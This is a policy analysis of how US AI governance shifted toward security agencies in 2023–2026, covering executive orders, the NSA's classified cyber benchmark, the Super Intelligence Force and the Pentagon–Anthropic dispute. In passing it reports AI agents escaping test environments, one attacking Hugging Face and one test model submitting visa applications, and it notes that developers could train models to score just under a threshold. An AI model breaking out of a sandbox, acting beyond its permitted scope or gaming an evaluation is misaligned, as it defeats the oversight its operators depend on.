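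Indonesian officials then used security language too. They threatened to close a US Navy medical laboratory in the country, Georgetown University reports, and alleged that the United States was spreading H5N1 as part of a biological warfare scheme. No good evidence supports the allegation, but it was easier to make because a military laboratory was handling local viruses. Indonesia's immediate complaint, however, was that samples had reached laboratories outside the WHO's network without its consent.

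Securitization probably wasn't the whole cause. The 2014 article objects to treating Indonesia as simply guarding its sovereignty, because governments in the region invoke sovereignty selectively. *The securitisation of avian influenza* (Curley and Herington, 2011) emphasizes domestic politics in comparing Indonesia with Vietnam. The poorer countries' grievance about vaccines would also have been fair without any talk of security. In 2011 WHO members agreed on a framework in which countries share samples and companies that benefit contribute vaccines, drugs or money, which is a fairly recognizable form of normal politics.

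### Scoring the episodes

| Episode | Did authority move to security bodies? | Did deliberation narrow? | Did it favor racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on biological weapons, 1968–1972 | No, they already had it, and gave up the weapons | Internal review, then an openly negotiated treaty | Not in the United States; the Soviet Union raced in secret |
| AIDS, from 2000 | Little sign of it | No, the issue gained a new forum | No |
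| US biodefense, from 2001 | Partly: civilians got most of the money, security agencies vetted people and threats | Most research stayed open, but nobody debated the total | Hasty building; no clear case of another state responding in kind |
| Flu samples, 2006–2011 | No | Sharing broke down before talks resumed | Yes, for vaccines |
| Flu papers, 2011–2012 | No | Closed meetings, loud public argument | No, researchers paused |

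No row in the table shows all three effects that critics attribute to a security frame: moving authority, closing debate and starting a race. The cases therefore refute the claim that a security frame always has these effects, but not the weaker claim that it often does. The three main episodes are famous ones that securitization scholars like to write about, rather than a random sample of all the times a government called something a security threat.

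The threats differed as well as the frames. Nixon faced a rival state, Bush an unidentified attacker, and the Security Council a virus. Any differences in the responses could therefore come from how the threats were described or from the threats themselves.

AI may differ from disease in two ways. First, Nixon gave up a weapon he thought the country could do without, while American and Chinese leaders expect AI to be useful for nearly everything. Second, in 2001 Congress could send billions of dollars to a health department that already had laboratories, scientists and long experience fighting epidemics. Without that department, the Army, which had studied anthrax for decades, would have been the obvious place to send the money.

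## Which agencies have gained authority over AI

When President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, no federal agency was responsible for examining new AI models before their release. He gave most of the work to the Department of Commerce, which had to start almost from nothing. Three years later, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models need special attention, and the director of national intelligence leads the president's AI task force.

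Some of the authority that security agencies have gained over AI was not taken from civilian agencies, because no agency had held it before. Much of it covers only how the military and intelligence agencies use AI in their own work. The Commerce Department did lose its strongest power over AI developers, but more than a year before the NSA director gained the power to decide which models need special attention.

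### What Commerce had and lost

Biden's order required any company training a very large model to tell the government about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The reporting threshold was initially 10²⁶ computing operations, and the commerce secretary could change it after consulting other departments, including Defense, and the director of national intelligence. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. A civilian department therefore got its strongest power over AI from a defense law, which suggests that invoking security doesn't always take decisions away from civilians. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it.

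The department also set up the US AI Safety Institute within its measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute had no legal power over companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before and after release.

In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which made the institute the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing. But it also required the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The NSA had announced an AI Security Center a year earlier, so it had both an office and a presidential instruction for this testing before Donald Trump returned to power. The Paris School would expect such routine work to come before the political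 drama.

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order in January 2025, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. His own order of January 23, reproduced by CustomsMobile, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The duty to report to Commerce ended and did not pass to the Pentagon or any other agency.

That June, Commerce dropped "safety" from its institute's name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. But the center still tested models, with an emphasis on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and became more concerned with security than before.

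### The order of June 2, 2026

The next change followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws alarmed officials in the spring of 2026. Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order doesn't name the model, but the House Republican Policy Committee's summary for legislators, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a danger that fits it: AI that finds unknown flaws, writes working attacks and runs complex operations with little human help.

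The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order mentions adversaries only once, as thieves of American technology, and most of its instructions concern protecting vulnerable systems. By Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's distinction, this is mainly risk-based securitization, with some language about "dominance".

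Section 2, on defense, requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to issue binding directives to protect civilian agencies' computers. CISA must also help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get better cybersecurity tools. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can find software flaws, check them and coordinate repairs.

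Section 3 covers new AI models:

- Clause (a) gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold for calling something a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination.
- Clause (b) has the same agencies design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and choose those partners together with the government.
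- Clause (c) rules out reading the section as authority for mandatory licenses, permits or clearance before release.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the agencies in clause (a) as a consortium led by the NSA. The order's text names no leader and lists the Treasury first. More importantly, though, the firm is right that an intelligence agency makes the final determination, rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

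Under Trump's AI executive order, NIST only advises the three agencies that build the benchmark. The order doesn't require the NSA director to consult NIST before making the determination, only the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser and the director of CISA. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) overstates NIST's role by including it among the agencies that establish the benchmark and that the NSA then consults.

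The change in who decides which AI models are covered is the closest thing in the record to a transfer of authority from civilians to a security agency. In 2023 the commerce secretary could decide, and the threshold was a public number. Now the NSA director decides by a secret standard. But the decision also matters less now, because developers of models above the 2023 threshold were legally required to report, whereas a developer that ignores the NSA's designation breaks no law.

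There is a reasonable case for classifying the benchmark, because attackers could learn from a published test of hacking ability which skills to look for, and developers could train their models to score just under the threshold. But classification also prevents outsiders from judging whether the threshold is sensible. Developers are somewhat better off, since the agencies are supposed to share assessments with them "as appropriate".

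The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before a public launch. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the draft had allowed up to 90 days, and industry representatives objected that this would delay their products. They got most of what they wanted. The longer period would probably have survived if the security agencies had fully controlled the policy.

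Clause (c) only prevents officials from using section 3 as a basis for licenses, though people sometimes describe it as a ban on licensing. Congress could still require licenses, and a president could look for authority in another law, as Biden did. For now, nobody at the NSA can use this order to stop a company from releasing a model.

### Soldiers and spies as customers

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum, including its instruction that made the Commerce institute the companies' main contact. Trump addressed the new memorandum to fifteen officials, but not to the commerce secretary, and the text does not mention the department. Commerce lost standing more than work, because it had itself given the institute the same role when it renamed it as a center in 2025, and nothing in NSPM-11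 removes that role.

Most of the memorandum concerns the agencies' own use of AI. It directs them to buy the newest models quickly from several suppliers, hire and train more staff, and share data. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) also emphasizes speed, and the effort to protect models and data centers from foreign theft.

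The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum revoked some of Biden's restrictions on these agencies. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, complains that the memorandum only pays lip service to constitutional rights. That objection is serious, but it concerns how the government might use AI against people rather than who governs AI, since an army that buys a model gains no say over who else may use it.

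Two parts of NSPM-11 do affect the companies directly, and one concerns contracts. Agencies must make sure that no supplier can switch off, degrade or substantially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though an agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year. A developer that earns a lot from the Pentagon may therefore find it hard to refuse other requests, including the "voluntary" early access in the June 2 order. But NSPM-11 doesn't list withholding a model from testing as an offense, so an official who canceled a contract for that reason would be reading the memorandum too broadly.

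The other part offers help against spies. The NSA and other agencies are to partner with willing companies, which may include sharing intelligence about threats, helping to vet employees and staging practice attacks. This is much of what Aschenbrenner thought only a government could provide.

NSPM-11 also orders a plan for secure computing centers and a test range for national security AI. Reports have put spending on the intelligence agencies' computing at $9 billion. The memorandum gives no figure and says the facilities will be commissioned only if Congress provides the money. More computers would let the agencies run and examine models without relying on a company's equipment, but wouldn't give the agencies a right to the models.

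This account may be incomplete, because Trump ordered a classified annex within 90 days and nobody outside the government can check whether it gives the agencies further powers.

A second memorandum a week later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), lets the NSA director issue emergency directives to protect national security systems, even when a contractor runs them for an agency. These are the government's own systems for intelligence, weapons and military command, so the power doesn't extend to AI developers in general. A committee on which the NSA has one of four seats will review the director's other binding directives and absorb those worth keeping, so the NSA gave up some of its freedom to act alone in this area.

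### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. The name reflects an order he issued five days earlier telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. Trump wrote that the force's purpose is to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans, in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

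Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force is a committee of officials who already have other jobs, although Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the military.

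Clayton's title may make the force look more like an intelligence operation than it is. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes him as a corporate lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and became intelligence director only in August 2026. Trump may have wanted a former financial regulator he trusted, and would perhaps have picked Clayton even if he had held another post. But Clayton does talk about a race. "The risk of not being first is high," he told *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

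The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), which started a 120-day period that runs until mid-February 2027. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists three committees. Michael leads the one on incident reporting, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement. The Department of Labor handles effects on jobs. Civilians lead two of the three committees, but the Pentagon leads the one on incident reporting, which will shape what the government learns from AI companies.

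The task force has no penalties of its own. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing. According to a White House account cited in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that it is relying on current law.

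It also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study the risks, under David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to coordinate Trump's AI policy and still advises him. Almost all of the first 13 members Trump appointed to the council were current or former heads of big technology companies (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). A task force under an intelligence chief will therefore get its main assessment of the danger from the industry. Khlaaf and West's complaint that companies decide how much risk is acceptable seems to fit this arrangement better than the fear of a takeover by spies.

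Incident reporting was urgent because AI companies had been slow to disclose incidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and others then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months late, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification.

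At a meeting on November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting such incidents. The members also discussed how to let banks, power companies and similar businesses report cyberattacks without fear of legal trouble. No federal body had collected incident reports from AI companies before, so this would be new authority. If the reports go mainly to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, Congress could come to rely on what those agencies choose to pass on, much as most legislators once relied on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

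On December 3, members of the force met companies that had signed the White House accord, a voluntary pledge from September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January, when the companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. The companies keep most of the authority, because they hire the auditors who check their controls and the government has so far only set dates.

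The Justice Department has a Super Intelligence Task Force, established by a memorandum of October 13. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that it coordinates investigations and lawsuits and includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division. Its concerns range from foreign governments to ordinary fraud. It has also taken over the work of a group that the attorney general formed in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. Officials who deal with foreign threats therefore belong to the body that may sue a state for regulating AI.

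### Where civilians still decide

The strongest federal power over AI is probably the control of chip exports, which still belongs to the Commerce Department. By May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and the Pentagon now classes both as Chinese military companies. As of May, the manufacturers had not shipped any of these chips, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of the model concerned to China.

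The Commerce Department, a civilian agency, still decides export licenses, which should have been among the first decisions to move to the military if treating AI as a contest with China had shifted authority there. Commerce approved sales to companies that the Pentagon now considers part of the threat. It became stricter in November, issuing a rule on Chinese developers who rent computing power abroad and adding seven Southeast Asian companies to a trade blacklist. Members of both parties want to go further and use the annual defense bill to permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. That would reduce Commerce's discretion, but the decision would move to Congress rather than the military.

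The FTC also has binding powers. In September 2026 one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Ferguson's seat on the Super Intelligence Force could tie the investigations more closely to the White House, but the FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, and its cases can be heard in open court.

States have filled part of the gap that Commerce left. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. New York's law, which also includes a reporting duty, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois employers have been liable since January 2026 for using AI in ways that discriminate against workers, a problem well outside the NSA's work.

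Congress has done much less. When the companies signed the accord, the Speaker of the House promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). This may change in January, because Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations, including one into the safety incidents that AI companies disclosed. Representative Lori Trahan is also rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and override only state laws weaker than its own rules.

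The table compares the end of 2023 with early December 2026. The last two columns describe the present.

| Decision | Body responsible in 2023 | Body responsible now | Binding or voluntary | Public or classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models need special scrutiny | Commerce | NSA director | Voluntary for developers | Classified |
| How to test models for cyber dangers | Commerce's institute, just starting | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with NIST advising | Voluntary for developers | Classified |
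| What developers must disclose about safety | Commerce | No federal body; California for the largest developers | Binding in California | Safety plans are public |
| How companies report AI incidents | Nobody | Michael's committee is designing a federal system; California has one | Federal system undecided; binding in California | Undecided at federal level |
| Whether to release a model | The company | The company | No federal approval needed | Up to the company |
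| Which AI chips China can buy | Commerce | Commerce | Binding | Rules public, licenses mostly confidential |
| Whether a company has misled consumers | FTC | FTC | Binding | Investigations confidential, lawsuits public |
| How civilian agencies protect their computers | CISA | CISA | Binding on agencies | Mostly public |
| How the military and spies use AI | Defense and intelligence agencies | The same agencies | Binding on agencies | Partly classified |

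Only the first two rows show a security agency taking over work that Commerce did or had begun, and both involve voluntary arrangements. Companies still make the most important decision, which is whether to release a model. Counting CISA as a security agency because it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security would add little to the shift, since CISA already had the power to direct civilian agencies in 2023.

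There is clearer evidence of secrecy than of a transfer of power. The threshold for special scrutiny was public in 2023, but people without a clearance can now read it only if the NSA shares it.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain now treats AI safety more as a security issue but has left a civilian department in charge. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. This narrower focus is one of the effects that critics of securitization predict. The institute works with defense and cybersecurity officials, but it remained in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and still has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

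The European Union is a better test because it deals with the same American models as the NSA. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, such as helping with cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models, ordering developers to restrict models or withdraw them from the market, and imposing fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A civilian regulator therefore has binding powers over a danger that the United States handles through a secret benchmark and voluntary cooperation.

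The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even if a private company operates them. If a system also has a civilian use, the Act still applies to that use. The exemption leaves European armies and intelligence services largely free to set their own rules for AI, but it doesn't let them decide which commercial models need scrutiny.

The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Commission has no counterpart to the NSA that could have taken on the role, so Europe's calmer language may not explain the difference.

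## Four disputes of 2026 over secrecy and speed

In 2026 the Trump administration became involved in four disputes over how fast AI should advance and how much outsiders should know about the government's part in it. In February the Pentagon declared an American AI company a security risk. In May Trump called off the signing of an order on testing new models. In August the White House finished the testing rules but did not publish them. In September Trump agreed to talks with China about AI while promising not to slow down. National security could explain each dispute, but so could commerce, politics and bureaucratic habit.

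### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Talks about putting its model, Claude, on the military's GenAI.mil platform began that September but failed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the company thought today's models were too unreliable to make lethal decisions alone. The Pentagon replied that a private firm should not dictate how the military operates.

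On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that officials had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which had received no notice or chance to respond.

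This was a securitizing move by almost any definition, because the president and the defense secretary accused Anthropic of endangering national security and took a step far outside normal purchasing. The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 27 | September 25 |
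| Law the Pentagon used | A defense procurement statute | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing a critic | Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable for military work |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She cited an internal Pentagon memo that raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press. She also thought the government's behavior didn't fit its stated fear of sabotage. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. The government also continued to discuss sensitive uses of Mythos with the company, and the NSA,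 which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly kept using an Anthropic model.

Hegseth's proposal is the weaker of these points. A buyer who depends on a product has good reason to worry that the supplier will refuse to cooperate, so Anthropic could have been both essential and unreliable. But officials who really expected the company to sabotage its software would hardly have wanted more of that software for their most sensitive work.

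In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered part of the contract. The judges accepted that the company's intentions were noble but held that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

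The two courts were partly answering different questions, so both could be right about the facts. Lin found that Anthropic had no secret way into a model once the military had installed it. Katsas was concerned with limits that Anthropic openly builds into a model before installation.

For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work, while other agencies may buy it. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings that favored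 the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The best explanation without securitization is that this was a dispute between a customer and a supplier. No army wants its software's uses in a war to be limited by a vendor's terms of use. That explains why the Pentagon would cancel the contract, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but not why contractors had to cut commercial ties with the company. In June, Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 dealt with much the same worry through rules for suppliers, which suggests that contract terms might have been enough.

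Lin attributes the rest to officials' desire to make an example of a company that had criticized them. If she is right, the security claim was a pretext, which is the abuse Wæver warned of in 1995. The claim would also fail Floyd's requirement of sincere intention.

The public could see much of this dispute because both sides argued it in the press and the lawsuits revealed the Pentagon's memo. The dispute's effect on speed is mixed. Other developers have learned that refusing the military can badly hurt their business, so they may accept military uses sooner. But the designation also deprived the Pentagon of one of the most capable models available, and nothing in the dispute made anyone train the next model faster.

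### The order that Trump put off

On May 21, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity after technology leaders had already gathered at the White House to watch, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). He said he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Press reports at the time also described technology executives lobbying against the order. The government was working on a draft dated May 24, and on June 2 Trump signed the final version, which capped the testing period at 30 days instead of 90.

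Trump made the decision himself. The public heard his reason and could read the final order, but not the drafts. The government has since refused to release the May 24 version, arguing in part that it contains legal advice.

This is the clearest case in the American record of an official citing a rival as the reason for less safety review, which the critics' claim about racing predicts. But the executives wanted the same outcome for commercial reasons, since a product earns nothing while it sits in a government laboratory. Trump could have been worried about China, persuaded by the executives, or both, and the order alone doesn't show which.

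Under his chip policy, the Commerce Department had by then approved large sales to Chinese buyers. A president whose main concern was keeping ahead of China in AI would probably have been more reluctant to sell it the hardware, so the sales make the commercial explanation somewhat more convincing. They aren't decisive evidence, because supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

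Even if the motive was commercial, the security frame may have helped, because "China will catch up" is a much stronger public argument against a safety test than "This will delay our products." Abiri makes a similar point about companies that want to avoid regulation. But the practical effect was limited, since the change saved developers at most 60 days per model, and only those who volunteered for the test.

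On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This action is harder to explain as part of a race. Protect Democracy, a nonpartisan group that campaigns against authoritarian government, states in its lawsuit's *Complaint* (2026) that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access to both models worldwide. The bureau relied on an export control power that it had never used to control access to an AI model. At first only government-approved "trusted partners" regained access to Mythos 5, and the bureau lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

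For 18 days, a civilian government body used a security law to hold back two of the most capable American models. The episode shows that the government can interrupt a release by stretching an existing law.

One explanation is that officials were pressuring a company they were already fighting in court. Protect Democracy also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. If so, the caution wasn't aimed only at Anthropic. But Protect Democracy makes that allegation "on information and belief", which means it believes the claim but cannot yet prove it.

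### The testing framework

The White House met the June order's deadline for the voluntary framework on early access to new models. On August 3 an official told reporters that the framework would stay private, saying the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing the next day.

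A day after that briefing, Defense One's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described the measures as secret and reported that lawmakers were attacking an "ad-hoc" AI strategy. Five weeks later the rules were still private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies did not have to publish the results of a review or reveal that they had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

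The government had apparently begun to restrict information about AI testing before August. In June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told the Commerce Department's testing center to stop publishing its findings. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked for the center to be allowed to publish where possible. He noted that its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the center to work with it, so he was arguing for openness on national security grounds.

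Other legislators objected on different grounds. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused Trump of failing to protect people from AI because he was "too busy cashing in". Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the NSA's review mandatory and punish companies that avoid it, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The bill would give the NSA much more power than Trump did, so a critic of the voluntary framework may not want civilians in charge.

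Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It asked for the procedure, the legal basis, the terms for companies and the identity of the trusted partners, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group supports rigorous testing but argues that an administration that has already retaliated against an AI company hasn't earned blind trust.

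The complaint cites GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July, as an example of the harm. The program relies on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on September 30, and Congress had to decide whether to renew it without having seen the program's terms.

In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request, but on October 30 the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework takes up seven of those pages, and another 46 are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*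 confirms the refusal. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cyber information, the confidentiality of business records, and its right to keep internal advice private. The first argument is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the national security exemption covers only properly classified information. Perhaps someone classified the framework later, or the official was speaking imprecisely. A judge may have to decide, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by early November.

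A commentator in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a better case for secrecy. He thinks the real use of early access is to give the government a head start, which could help with both cyberattacks and cyberdefense. He also suspects there isn't much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. That may well be true of a seven-page document, but outsiders have reason to want to read a test that thin.

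Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* acknowledges that attackers could misuse some details of the tests, but argues that this doesn't justify hiding definitions and criteria. This seems the more sensible position, because the benchmark is classified separately and seven pages of procedure probably contain little that would help a hacker.

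The most likely explanation for the secrecy, other than securitization, is that companies want commercial confidentiality and officials want to keep their options open. The names of the trusted partners come from customer lists that the companies submitted in confidence, and competitors would want to see them. Officials can also easily change unpublished rules, or apply them more leniently to a favored company. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left and right wanted publication and that the preview largely left out open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to use. The framework can delay a large company by a month at most, but a small one might lose more time trying to find out what the government expects.

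On October 9, the Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes that would leave the benchmark classified. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluations. These centers have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers. It also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

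Publishing the criteria would do more for public debate than using outside assessors, since a company the government turned down could at least cite the rule. The assessors would help catch technical errors, but they work under Defense Department contracts and would report in secret, so voters would learn nothing from them. They would also be poorly placed to tell the Pentagon that its whole approach was wrong.

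### Deeks on the double black box

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, examines this kind of problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Even the people who build an advanced AI system often can't explain why it produced a particular answer. A security agency that uses such a system also keeps its work classified, so legislators, judges and inspectors face two barriers. Deeks worries that they won't be able to tell whether the agency is acting lawfully and competently, or to make it justify its choices.

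She writes mainly about how security agencies use AI themselves, such as to choose targets or carry out cyber operations, but her argument also fits the NSA's benchmark reasonably well. If a model scores just below the secret threshold, a legislator can't tell whether the model is harmless or the test is bad. The NSA's own experts may not be certain either, so declassifying the test would remove only one of the barriers.

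One of Deeks's remedies borrows from the law on covert action, meaning operations in which the United States hides its role. A president must approve these in writing and inform the intelligence committees of Congress. Deeks would apply a similar rule to a short list of high-risk uses of AI. This would make one elected person responsible for each decision and create a record. But it would share a weakness with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose few well-informed members became keen supporters of the weapons they oversaw.

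Deeks also hopes for help from technology companies, allied governments and American states, which are outside the usual system of oversight. They sometimes know about secret programs or have power over them, and may have their own reasons to object. Anthropic did roughly what she had in mind when it refused what the Pentagon wanted from Claude and explained why in public, which is how most people heard about the disagreement. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the next company will have to weigh the loss of its defense business before doing the same. Companies also have a conflict of interest as watchdogs, since they sell to the agencies they would be watching.

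### A channel to Beijing

On September 25, after Trump's summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular government dialogue on AI, Axios reported. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. On September 26, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on September 29 he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

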